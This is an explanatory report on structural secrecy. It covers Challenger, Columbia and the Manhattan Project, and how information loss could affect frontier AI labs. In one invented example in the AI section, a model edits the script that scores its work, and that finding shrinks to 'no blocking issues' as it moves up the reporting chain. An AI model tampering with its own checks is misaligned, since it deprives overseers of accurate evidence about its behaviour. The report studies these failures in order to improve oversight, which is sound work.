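# Structural secrecy and compartmentalized risk information in AI labs

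## What is structural secrecy?

Structural secrecy is a term from the sociology of organizations for information that goes missing because of how an organization divides its work, ranks its people and routes its reports, without anyone meaning to hide it. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. Her paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) defines it as the way an organization's structure and "regulatory relations" make it harder to know and understand what people do at work.

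The causes she lists are ordinary. As an organization grows, people in one unit can no longer see what people in another are doing. Specialists use a vocabulary that colleagues elsewhere cannot follow, and managers fall behind a changing technology because keeping up takes time from their main job. Physical distance and differences in rank also impede communication. Rules meant to spread information can backfire by giving people more paperwork than they read. The definition also covers overseers, through the phrase "regulatory relations." A safety reviewer who gets the facts from the unit under review can challenge only what that unit presents.

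Structural secrecy is one part of Vaughan's explanation of why NASA kept flying for years with booster seals that came back damaged. She argues that the engineers and managers closest to the boosters slowly came to regard the damage as normal, and that pressure to produce on budget and on schedule made continuing to fly seem proper. Structural secrecy explains why nobody outside that group stepped in.

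### Challenger as a case of information flow

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments. At each joint, a primary rubber O-ring and a secondary one behind it had to keep the hot gas inside. They had to seal quickly because the joint began to open within a fraction of a second of ignition, but cold rubber is hard and slow to move. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring sealed late, gas could get past it, and by then the secondary ring might no longer be positioned to seal the joint. Since December 1982, NASA had listed the seals as a part without backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle.

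The engineers' limit of 53°F was the lowest seal temperature of any earlier flight, in January 1985. After that flight, Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had passed the primary ring. The forecast for the morning of January 28 was about 26°F. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven crew members died.

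NASA approved shuttle launches through a hierarchy of reviews, described in the Rogers Commission's 1986 report on the Challenger accident. Contractors certified their hardware at Level IV, the lowest level, and each higher level relied on the one below it.

| Level | Who sat there | What they knew of the engineers' objection before launch |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Morton Thiokol, the contractor | Raised it, then withdrew it |
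| III | Lawrence Mulloy, booster project manager, and his superior Stanley Reinartz, both of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | Heard the objection and the reversal |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, shuttle program manager at Johnson Space Center | Nothing |
| I | Jesse Moore, Associate Administrator for Space Flight | Nothing |

The formal review had cleared the flight on January 15. On the afternoon of January 27, after crosswinds had forced a postponement, mission managers asked everyone to call if a problem came up. Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard the forecast and called. In a first conference call at 5:45 p.m., they said they thought NASA should delay. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, took this as a recommendation to wait and advised telling Aldrich. Reinartz testified that he had heard only questions to look into.

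The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy disputed the data. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back with a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

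The objection stopped at Level III. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to take it to Level II. Within the hour, he and Mulloy spoke with Aldrich by telephone about the possibility that rough seas would keep the recovery ships from retrieving the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the seals. Mulloy said this was because the seals were "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved".

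Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas, and Kennedy Space Center director Richard Smith all later told the Commission's chairman, William Rogers, that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. William Lucas, who ran Marshall, knew part of what had happened. Reinartz and Mulloy told him in the early evening that Thiokol had a concern, and at 5 a.m. that it was settled. Lucas was not in the launch chain and passed nothing on because, he said, that was not the reporting channel.

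Thomas testified that he would not have launched had he known of the warning, and the Commission thought a launch highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. But officials questioned after a disaster have a strong incentive to say this, and another warning that morning did get further up the chain. Rockwell, another shuttle contractor, was worried about ice on the launch pad, and its representative told a meeting less than three hours before liftoff that the company could not assure a safe flight. Aldrich heard this but took it as a concern, not a request to stop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, which also reported Moore's testimony that he learned of neither warning until after the launch. A warning that reaches the right level is more likely to be acted on, but the person there still has to recognize it as a warning.

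The teleconference also limited what participants knew about the other sites. It had no video link, and Thiokol muted its line during its caucus. Vaughan writes that nobody in Alabama or Florida knew that the engineers in Utah still objected, and that the engineers did not know that people at the other sites expected NASA to call off the launch. The testimony qualifies this a little. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, spent the caucus arguing for delay with Mulloy, in front of Reinartz, and argued again after the call. Both NASA managers therefore knew that at least one man from Thiokol was still unhappy, but they could not tell what people in Utah thought. The participants never met afterwards to compare notes. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that they learned what had happened at the other sites only when she sent them her manuscript.

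The concept fits the years before the launch even better than it fits that night. In July 1985, after a seal had failed on an earlier flight, Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, a formal flag on a flight-safety issue. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers when they reviewed Challenger. The Commission and its witnesses traced several channels that could have carried the news, and each one missed Level II for a dull administrative reason:

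- A joint group of Thiokol and Marshall engineers was testing the seals, with growing alarm among some of them, but Level II was not in its reporting line.
- Marshall ordered new booster casings in order to test better joints. The money came straight from headquarters, so the purchase never crossed Aldrich's desk.
- NASA required every project to log its flight anomalies and send them up. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, and so it sent no anomaly reports about it.

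Boisjoly had also described his fears in a memo to Lund on July 31, 1985, with copies to colleagues at Thiokol (reproduced by the Online Ethics Center). Aldrich missed all of this without anyone having to lie to him.

No one had yet worked out some of the missing knowledge, although NASA and Thiokol had the data. After the accident, two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, plotted seal damage against temperature for every launch to date, which no one had done before. In Vaughan's account, the chart showed a conclusive link between cold and damage.

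### Why the warnings looked weak when they arrived

Vaughan argues that the engineers encountered the damage piecemeal, in forms that made it easy to accept, although in hindsight the years of scorched seals look like one long warning. Signals were mixed when a flight came back with damage, the engineers made a fix, and several undamaged flights followed. They were weak when the engineers traced the damage to a local circumstance that was unlikely to recur. They became routine when damage was frequent, and the repetition led the engineers to give each one less weight. She thinks that if every flight had come back damaged from the same cause, the signal would have been strong enough to shake the group's belief that the risk was acceptable.

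The warnings also lost force because NASA used alarming words routinely. Boisjoly's 1985 memo used the word "catastrophe", which was a category on a NASA form. More than 700 of the shuttle's parts had the same rating as the boosters, so a colleague could read the memo as a correct statement of the boosters' formal rating, though outsiders later read it as a cry of alarm. When NASA's engineers and managers wanted to convey danger to each other, they used understatement, such as "a long day".

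The argument on the night before the launch had the same weakness. Boisjoly said that cold made the damage worse and pointed to the flight of January 1985. Someone on the call replied that soot had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that far more had got past on the cold flight, but he could not put a number on his concern when the others asked for one. They worked in an engineering culture that trusted numbers, so they took his concern as a hunch and the 75°F flight as evidence against it.

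Vaughan maintains that everyone at NASA knew about the recurring O-ring damage and that the secrecy concerned how serious it was, while the Commission stressed how little had reached the top. The two accounts are closer than they sound. When Aldrich reread the old readiness reviews, he found that they did mention erosion, at first with figures and later only as another instance that was not of concern. Level II had therefore been told about the damage but not the reasons to worry about it.

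### Concealment and classification

Structural secrecy differs from deliberate concealment, although the two can look the same to people higher up. Vaughan calls deliberate concealment individual secrecy, in which somebody breaks a rule to keep others from finding out. She expected to find this when she began her research, but reported that NASA's rules allowed the supposed violations she examined. In her best example, Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore", while at NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after extra review. She adds that the Commission, which had three months to finish and staff investigators who condensed the evidence for it, lost context in much the way NASA had.

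The Presidential Commission saw more fault than that. It objected to a tendency among Marshall's managers to contain serious problems and solve them internally, and a later chapter of its report states that NASA played down the joint problem in briefings to management. Whether the Marshall managers knowingly took the risk is still disputed. The case is hard to classify either way, because Reinartz made a choice and said so, but the rule of thumb he followed, that a resolved technical question belonged at his level, came from the organization.

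It also shows that a warning can be overruled at one level of an organization and never reach a higher one. Thiokol's managers heard their engineers' objection and overruled it, and the objection never reached Aldrich and Moore. A remedy for the first problem, such as a stronger veto for engineers, would do little for the second.

Security classification differs from both. A government or company restricts information openly and on purpose, usually to keep it from rivals or spies. It may compartmentalize the work, so that each person sees only a part, and grant access by need-to-know, meaning each person sees only what their own task requires. People under such rules generally know that some information is off limits to them. No such rule kept the O-ring data from Aldrich. But classification can unintentionally produce structural secrecy when a restriction meant to stop leaks also blocks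 the path a warning would have taken.

### The AI setting

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model's behavior comes from training, not from code that programmers write line by line. During training, which can take months, a large cluster of chips adjusts the model's internal numbers, first using vast amounts of text and other data, then using tasks and feedback. Engineers save versions of the model along the way, called checkpoints.

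Evaluation means testing what a model or checkpoint can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or would work around its instructions. Internal deployment means using the model inside the company to write code or run experiments, and often begins before the public has heard of the model. Release makes the model available to customers or to everyone.

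Labs make decisions about these steps in different ways. A large training run uses so much computing power that senior research leaders or the chief executive normally have to approve it. Decisions about evaluation are mostly left to the teams that run the tests. Internal deployment is the hardest step to observe from outside, and the approval it needs varies with the company and the model. Release tends to have the most formal approval process. Under the policies in force in 2025, OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on a release with advice from an internal safety group. At Anthropic, the chief executive made that decision together with an officer responsible for the policy.

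Companies began to publish such policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organization that tests AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve companies that had published one. The policies cover how a company will test for severe risks, secure its models, safeguard their deployment and hold itself accountable. Like NASA's reviews, even a sound policy depends on the information that reaches the people who apply it.

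This report examines the claim that a lab's structure and security rules may together keep anomaly reports from its decision-makers. An anomaly report is a record that a system did something unexpected that may bear on its safety. The decision-makers are the people or bodies that authorize a model's training, internal use or release. Labs have the conditions Vaughan lists: specialized teams, a technology that changes by the month, and deadlines. They also deliberately limit what their own staff may know in order to protect valuable models and methods, a factor that played no part in the O-ring case. Suppose an engineer sees odd behavior in one checkpoint and an evaluator on another team sees something similar in a later one, but neither may read the other's logs. Each has a weak signal, and the executive who approves the release may get a summary that mentions neither.

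That scenario is hypothetical, and it may not be typical. A lab is far smaller than NASA and its contractors, and many of its leaders have been researchers themselves. The second reason is weaker than it seems, since NASA's managers were also trained as engineers.

Concealment is a serious rival explanation. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall point out that AI companies often control how risk information is produced and shared, both inside and outside the firm, and may have incentives to suppress or distort it, as tobacco, drug and chemical companies did. Motives are hard to judge from outside. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* expresses confidence that frontier labs keep some safety research to themselves but much less confidence about why, and it allows that benign reasons may be enough to explain it.

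Showing structural secrecy at a lab requires evidence that a report existed, that the person who authorized the next step did not have it, and that a reporting line or access rule kept it from them. If someone deliberately withheld the report, or the person who authorized the step read it and went ahead anyway, the failure was not structural secrecy.

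## How does a warning lose content on its way to the top?

An engineer who finds a fault in a system knows more about it than she can put in a report, including how the test worked, what it left out and how worried she is. Her report then goes up through several people, each of whom rewrites it for the next. Sociologists, economists and psychologists have described a number of ways this process weakens a warning, and most don't require anyone to act in bad faith.

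### What drops out at each level

Technical understanding is often lost first. Vaughan writes that the shuttle had 60 million parts, and that launch reviewers received so much information about them that they relied on spoken briefings. NASA had also handed much of its engineering to contractors. Many of its own engineers now supervised contractors and did paperwork, so the people who might have explained the hardware to management were becoming less familiar with it too.

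People never report some of what they know. According to Vaughan, several people on the call the night before Challenger's launch had information that might have changed the outcome and kept it to themselves. Some deferred to rank. Others felt they had not worked on the boosters recently enough to speak, and left the talking to the few engineers who were presenting.

Managers also protect their time by asking to hear only about exceptions, meaning results outside an agreed limit. No large organization could run without such a rule, but it means managers don't hear about a result just inside the limit, even if five teams each have one. People also loosen the limit as they get used to a fault, as NASA's booster project did with its eroded seals.

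March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, a book first published in 1958, discuss a loss that they call uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person cannot check it and can only decide how far to trust whoever drew it. An invented example from an AI lab shows how quickly this can happen:

- An engineer writes that a model edited the script that scores its work in 3 of 200 runs. She adds that she tested only coding tasks and that the logs for half of the runs are missing.
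- Her team lead reports a 1.5% rate of tampering on coding tasks.
- The head of evaluations reports a low rate of tampering, with a fix planned.
- The summary for the executive who approves the release has one line on the subject: testing complete, no blocking issues.

Each of these people could defend what they wrote. But the executive has no way to know that only code was tested, or that some runs had no logs and couldn't be checked for tampering, so the rate may really be 3%. NASA's launch process included a similar step. Before each flight, every work group had to classify its component as an "Acceptable Risk", and Vaughan observes that engineers routinely turned technical uncertainty into certainty when they assigned this label.

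The economists Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), added self-interest as a cause. Officials depend on their superiors for promotion and budgets, so they tend to emphasize news that reflects well on them and play down the rest. Each official may distort a report only slightly, but the distortions add up as it moves up the hierarchy. This is a borderline case of structural secrecy, because an official may put the good news first without thinking or leave out the bad news on purpose.

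### The loss formula

Losses compound from level to level. If each level passes on a share *r* of what it receives, a share *r*^*n* survives *n* levels. If six levels each pass on 90%, about 53% of the warning (0.9^6) reaches the top, so almost half is lost even though the person at each level is fairly conscientious. For 90% to reach the top, each of the six would have to pass on more than 98%.

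The 90% figure is an assumption chosen for illustration, and its meaning depends on what *r* measures. If *r* is the share of the text passed on, a manager who receives reports from five subordinates and writes one of the same length has to cut four-fifths of the text. After three such levels, less than 1% of the words are left. Hierarchies are supposed to condense text this way, and a good one-page summary can keep everything that matters. The formula is more useful if *r* is the chance that a level passes on one crucial fact, such as the missing logs in the example above. The chance that the fact reaches the top is then 53%.

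Even in this form, the formula assumes that every level loses the same share of the message, that losses at different levels are independent, that the message has only one route, and that nobody restores what someone else removed. Real organizations break all of these assumptions. The Challenger objection reached Level III in full and stopped there, so an average loss rate would hide the one step that mattered. Losses also follow a pattern, because people tend to cut doubts and caveats before conclusions. A superior can also bypass the levels between by phoning the engineer, and Downs pointed out that an experienced official learns to discount what subordinates send.

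The assumption that a warning has only one route matters most in practice. Cutting a chain from six levels to three raises a warning's chance of reaching the top from 53% to 73%. Keeping all six levels and adding a second, independent chain of the same length raises it to 78%. The second chain helps much less if both start from the same summary, because any caveat the summary omits is missing from both.

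### Evidence that nobody holds in full

The formula describes a single warning moving up a single reporting line. But sometimes no unit has a warning to pass up, because the evidence is spread over several units and looks harmless in each.

In this invented example, 1% of models of a certain kind have a dangerous tendency. Five teams examine one such model in different ways, and each finds a sign that appears in 40% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 models, 40 of the 100 dangerous ones and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones would show the sign. So just under 4% of the 1,030 models that show it are dangerous, and a team that sees the sign is right to think the model is probably fine.

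The signs are easier to combine as odds. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each independent sign multiplies them by four, so after five signs they are 1,024 to 99.

| Independent signs, taken together | Chance that the model has the tendency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 5 | 91% |

If the lab's rule is to escalate at 20%, each team correctly decides not to escalate. If any three had combined their evidence, their estimate would have passed 20%. An executive who asked all five teams for their estimates would still miss this, because she would hear "4%" five times and might reasonably take the average. She needs to know what each team saw, and that they saw different things. If access rules keep the teams from reading each other's results and nobody above them has all five, nobody can combine the evidence.

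The result in this example depends heavily on the five signs being independent. Five teams that use the same test questions, or the same faulty logging tool, may all be reporting the same thing. If their five signs amount to only two independent ones, the pooled figure is about 14%, which is below the limit, but someone who treated them as five would report 91%. An error in the other direction is also possible. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each leans toward guilty, so counting their votes as independent produces a confident guilty verdict, even though the combined evidence is three facts to two in the suspect's favor.

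Whoever pools the reports must also count the teams that found nothing. If ten teams looked and only five saw a sign, then with the same invented figures, each of the five blank results multiplies the odds by two-thirds, and the pooled chance falls from 91% to about 58%. That is still far above the limit, but someone who collects only alarms will overestimate the danger.

If the limit were lower, the warning signs would reach leadership even if the teams didn't pool their results. At a limit of 3%, each of the five teams would escalate. But with five independent tests, about 41% of harmless models would also trigger at least one report, and too many reports would cause problems too.

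### What groups do with scattered evidence

An obvious remedy is to have the five teams meet. Psychologists have tested something close to this since the 1980s in experiments called hidden profiles. The experimenter divides the facts among the members of a group so that each person's share favors the wrong choice, even though the full set supports the right one.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students at Miami University to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A was the best, with eight good attributes and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups of four, every member read all the attributes. In the others, each member read only two of A's good attributes but all four of the bad ones. Together, the members of these groups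 still had the full information about the candidates, and the experimenters had told everyone that other members might have different information.

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Choosing at random would have given 33%, so discussion did not correct the misleading impression these groups started with. In the version designed to make one rival look best, support for that rival rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, most of which they had all known beforehand.

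Stasser and Titus explain this with a sampling model, in which a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up, compared with one chance for a fact that only one person knows. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better when members disagreed at the outset, since disagreement should draw out more facts, but the results did not support this. All seven groups that found A when information was divided among members happened to include at least two people who favored A from the start.

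Later work has repeated the main finding many times. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups with full information (cited in Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024, *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*). The size of the effect depends on whether that figure compares probabilities or odds. If 80% of groups with full information reach the right answer, the share with divided information that do so would be 10% if the figure compares probabilities, or 33% if it compares odds.

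Sharing every fact may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information, then a written discussion that included every fact. The participants still hardly ever found the best option. The paper's explanation is that people evaluate new information in line with the preference they already have. This suggests that a lab team convinced by its own clean results may discount another team's worrying ones even after reading them.

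These are student experiments with no consequences for anyone, and they leave out much of what an organization has. The participants are usually strangers, of equal rank, who meet once for less than an hour. Stasser and Titus took the candidate descriptions away before the discussion, so their students worked from memory, whereas an engineer can reopen a log. Several studies have tried changing one of these conditions:

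- **Experienced people.** Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, ran the test on 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organizations, in groups of three. Of the 42 groups that agreed on a candidate, eight (19%) chose the best one. Eight other board members who saw all the facts had each picked that candidate without difficulty.
- **Real stakes.** The experimenters in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* paid people for good decisions and gave them the same goals. Most groups still chose wrongly, mainly because members misremembered facts. When someone got a shared fact wrong, others could correct it. Nobody could correct a mistake about a fact that only one person had.
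- **People who know each other.** Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, set groups a crime to solve. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when the clues were divided.

The last result favors companies whose teams talk to each other over those that keep them apart. The success rate also varies with the experimental set-up. In the experiment by Sharika and colleagues, 23 of 44 groups found the right answer, but the experimenters let them take notes into the discussion and told them to give every attribute equal weight. So there is no fixed failure rate that would apply to an AI lab, where nobody knows the right answer in advance and the evidence does not come as a list of equal points.

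Two other findings from the Dutch study matter for a release meeting. The board members were fairly confident in their choices, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Half of the groups used a structured procedure, either assigning each member a candidate to argue for or filling in a table of pros and cons. Three of those 21 groups chose correctly, compared with five of the 21 without a procedure. The difference is too small to show that the procedures did harm, but they did not help, and they left people feeling they had weighed the options better.

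Teams in general tend to perform better when they share more information, according to Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, a meta-analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups. Hidden-profile research adds that meetings are a weak way to get people to share information unless someone is assigned to ask each person what they alone know.

### The foam strike on Columbia

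The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows several of these mechanisms in one decision. About 82 seconds after liftoff on January 16, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and breached the leading edge of the left wing. During re-entry on February 1, hot gas entered through the breach and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members. In the 16 days between, engineers tried to find out how bad the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report traces what happened to their question.

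Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. In October 2002 a large piece had come off the same part of the tank, and the shuttle program decided not to log it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required a closer look before the next launch. In *System Effects*, Vaughan draws on her time on the Board's staff to compare the case with Challenger's. She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the foam, as they had about the booster seals, but not how serious it was. Each time the project's engineers and managers judged the foam safe, their conclusion went up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next assessment. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and could not run their own tests to challenge that conclusion. The belief that the foam was safe persisted even after the accident. A few days later Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, held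 up a similar piece of foam at a press conference, said "We were comfortable with it," and discounted it as a probable cause.

During Columbia's flight, a group of NASA and contractor engineers called the Debris Assessment Team estimated the damage with a program named Crater. Its developers had calibrated it on foam pieces of about 3 cubic inches, but the piece that hit the shuttle was hundreds of times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this result because the program usually overestimated damage. They did not conclude that the shuttle was in danger, but they had many doubts about their analysis.

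Those doubts faded in two steps, a clear example of what March and Simon described. First, one of the team's slides had the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which a busy manager would take as reassurance. A line of small type at the bottom compared the volume of the whole foam ramp on the tank, 1,920 cubic inches, with 3 cubic inches for the tests. Edward Tufte, a specialist in data display whose critique the Board printed in its report, argued that the layout buried the most important fact on the page. Then, on January 24, the engineers presented their slides to the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, who told the mission's senior managers in a spoken summary that the foam did not threaten the safety of the flight.

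The US military had equipment that could photograph the shuttle in orbit, and photographs might have settled the matter. The Board counted three requests for them. The head of the group that studied launch film asked a shuttle manager on January 17. On January 21 a contractor's manager telephoned another shuttle manager on the debris team's behalf, and Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, emailed a manager in NASA's engineering directorate. Rocha's request went through the engineering chain of command instead of the mission's, and the mission's managers thought the engineers wanted the photographs but didn't need them.

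By January 22, two managers had made inquiries with the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who had a formal requirement for pictures. Nobody she asked claimed one, and she had the inquiry stopped without tracing it back to the debris team. Rocha wrote an angry email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

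Part of the warning did reach Ham. She knew that someone wanted pictures and said no, so to some extent she overruled a request. But the request had reached her without its reasons or the names of the people behind it, and she had not heard that the damage estimate was based on tests with much smaller pieces of foam. The debris team could not show a pressing need for photographs without the evidence that the photographs would have provided.

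Better information might not have saved the crew. Senior managers doubted that anyone could repair serious damage in orbit, which gave them less reason to look for it. At the Board's request, NASA later studied what it could have done if it had known about the breach within the first days of the flight. It judged that launching the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew would have been very difficult but feasible.

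## What did compartmentalization do to safety and judgment in the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's program to build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Physicists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago studied chain reactions, huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare explosive form of uranium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. The Army deliberately kept people apart, whereas at NASA information went missing even though no rule separated engineers.

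### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that his rule was for each man to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". One reason was security. Groves worried that enemies would piece together scraps of information. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) reproduces a passage of the memoir in which he gives this as his reason for controlling what newspapers and magazines printed. His other reason was efficiency. He thought scientists who could see the whole project would turn to its more interesting parts instead of doing their own jobs.

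The Army enforced the rule strictly. According to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. An engineer at Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, told the museum that he worked night and day separating uranium without understanding the overall picture or ever using the word "uranium". Bill Wilcox, a chemist there, recalled in the museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* that he called the metal "Tuballoy" under threat of prison.

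The project was also kept secret from people who might have overseen Groves. When President Roosevelt authorized it in March 1942, he asked for "absolute secrecy", which officials came to read as an order to hide the project's existence, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Documents from Restricted Data*. In one respect, the project's leaders feared Congress more than Germany, because Congress could cut off their funding. In February 1945, Congressman Albert Engel threatened to do so unless someone told him what the money was for. Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused, and Engel eventually gave way. Harry Truman had tried to audit the project as a senator, but Groves said in 1965 that, as far as he knew, Truman learned about it only when he became president.

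For a long time, Groves's staff could not make the barrier, the porous filter that one of the Oak Ridge plants depended on. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, Groves says he saw no reason to tell one of his superiors that things were going badly. Groves found this convenient, but thought nobody in the superior's position should have let him go "freewheeling". Because the superior had not asked and Groves had not told him, the superior could not have weighed the risk of failure.

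### The exception at Los Alamos

Most of the scientists wanted to talk freely. In June 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote a policy that Wellerstein describes as an attempt to find a middle ground between their wishes and Groves's rule. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where senior scientists discussed problems outside their specialties, because he thought the laboratory could not solve its hardest problems otherwise. The scientists could speak openly inside the fence because the Army isolated them from the outside, controlling what information left and even reading their letters.

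Oppenheimer gained criticism as well as information. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls arriving as an unknown in his twenties and telling Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, that Bethe's ideas were crazy. Bethe put him in charge of a group. Niels Bohr, whom the other physicists revered, later asked to see Feynman before a meeting because the others agreed with everything Bohr said.

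Lower-ranking staff did not have this freedom. The Army sent technically gifted young men to Los Alamos to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the work, the group worked nights, invented better methods, and finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. But Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising, and the group had begun running several problems through the machines at once, so the speedup was not due only to the explanation.

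Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Chicago laboratory, thought compartmentalization had slowed the project. He told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready about eighteen months sooner if people who knew separate parts of the answer had been free to combine them. Groves countered that most people worked faster when they kept to their own task. Szilard did support some secrecy. Before the project existed, he had wanted physicists to keep their work on chain reactions quiet, according to Physics Today.

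Nobody can check Szilard's estimate of eighteen months, but he and Groves could each point to real cases. Feynman toured the Chicago groups early in the war and made a suggestion that solved, in half an hour, a problem one group had worked on for three months. In Groves's favor, the scientists saw only some of what could delay the project, and a colloquium could do little about a late shipment or an unfinished building. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) stresses that Groves understood the scientists' work as one of many critical components.

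### The hazard at Oak Ridge

The rule's effect on safety is clearest at Oak Ridge. When a neutron splits an atom of uranium-235, the explosive form, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split others. If enough of the material is close together, the reaction sustains itself. Outside a bomb, the usual result is a burst of heat and radiation that can kill people nearby, not a nuclear explosion. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so uranium dissolved in water can become dangerous with a small fraction of the amount a bomb would need. Containers that are harmless alone can also be dangerous side by side.

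In Feynman's account, Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, discovered the hazard while looking into a different problem. Staff at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, despite written instructions from Los Alamos, and Segrè said he would have to go and watch them. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep what Los Alamos knew at Los Alamos, but Segrè insisted. Walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked if they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and they didn't know it might explode until he asked about it.

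Feynman says the Army's first reaction was that it should never have let any information reach Oak Ridge, because now everyone was upset. Army officers had considered the danger. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much in purified form, but they did not know about the effect of water. In one way, this partial knowledge was worse than none, because it gave them a reason to stop asking about the danger.

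Oppenheimer had Segrè survey the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts, one for solutions and Feynman's for dry powder. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge and found more problems than Segrè had. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall, a problem no one could see by looking at one room at a time.

Before the meeting at which Feynman was to explain all this, a lieutenant passed on a colonel's order to tell the staff what to do but not why. Oppenheimer had given Feynman a list of technically able people who had to attend, and had told him to say, if they didn't, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. Feynman used that statement to demand that the staff be given a full explanation, arguing that people couldn't follow safety rules they didn't understand. The colonel thought for five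 minutes and agreed.

The boxes behind the wall support Feynman's argument. A rule limiting the number of boxes in a room would not have covered them, but someone who knew that neutrons pass through walls could have spotted the danger without a rule. After the talk, staff at Oak Ridge formed small groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plants. Feynman returned a few months later to review the new designs, in which the engineers had tried to ensure that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up. He couldn't read the blueprints, so he pointed at a symbol to find out if it was a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. By luck, he had picked a valve that the engineers had missed.

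Feynman was a gifted storyteller speaking decades later, and he was not present for Segrè's visit. Other sources support the outline of his story. A Nuclear Museum profile reports that he helped engineers at Oak Ridge calculate safe ways to store material. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, a local tourism article that draws on James Gleick's biography of Feynman, places his visit at Y-12 in 1944. The dialogue and the claim that the plant would have blown up rest on his memory. That claim is hard to reconcile with his remark that Oak Ridge was then producing only tiny amounts of uranium-235. With so little material, there was probably still time to find the mistake.

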